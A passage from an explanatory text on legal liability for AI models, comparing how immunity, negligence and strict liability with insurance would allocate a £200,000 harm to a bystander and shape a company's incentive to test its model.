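Here the neighbour has to prove the answer was a defect, but not that the company was careless. The company's insurer pays the £200,000. The man can claim too, though a court would reduce his compensation because he ignored the warnings. An insurer that expected to pay for most of the £100,000 of harm would charge much less if the company ran the test, so the company has a reason to run it.

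Some faults would remain even after the test. If the insurer charged £30,000 a year to cover them and the model earned nothing, the company might not publish the model, however useful it was, and a hobbyist almost certainly would not publish one. The rule would also work only if insurers were willing to sell the cover, which is doubtful at present.

| Rule | Who bears the neighbour's £200,000 | Who has a financial reason to take care |
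|---|---|---|
| Full immunity | The neighbour, apart from £15,000 from the user | The user |
| Conditional protection, if the company met the conditions | The neighbour, apart from £15,000 from the user | The user, and the company as far as the conditions require |
| Negligence only, if the company was careless | The company, with perhaps a little from the user | The user, and the company where a court can judge its care |
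| Strict liability with insurance | The insurer | The company, the insurer and, to a lesser extent, the user |

The rules would lead to more similar outcomes if the facts were different. If a student with no money had published the model, the neighbour would be almost as badly off under negligence as under immunity. If the man had asked for the mixture in order to hurt the neighbour, a court applying a negligence rule would probably hold only him liable. Strict liability might not help the neighbour either, because an accurate answer about chemistry is not obviously a defect.

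A legislature could also stop the man from suing, because he chose to use the model, but let the neighbour claim against the company. The US law on older aircraft makes the same distinction, since people outside the aircraft can still sue its manufacturer. The company would save whatever it might have owed the man, and the neighbour could still recover the £200,000 if the company was at fault. The company would keep most of its reason to run the test where the people at risk were mainly bystanders, but would have almost none where a fault could hurt only users, such as bad advice about their own medicines.
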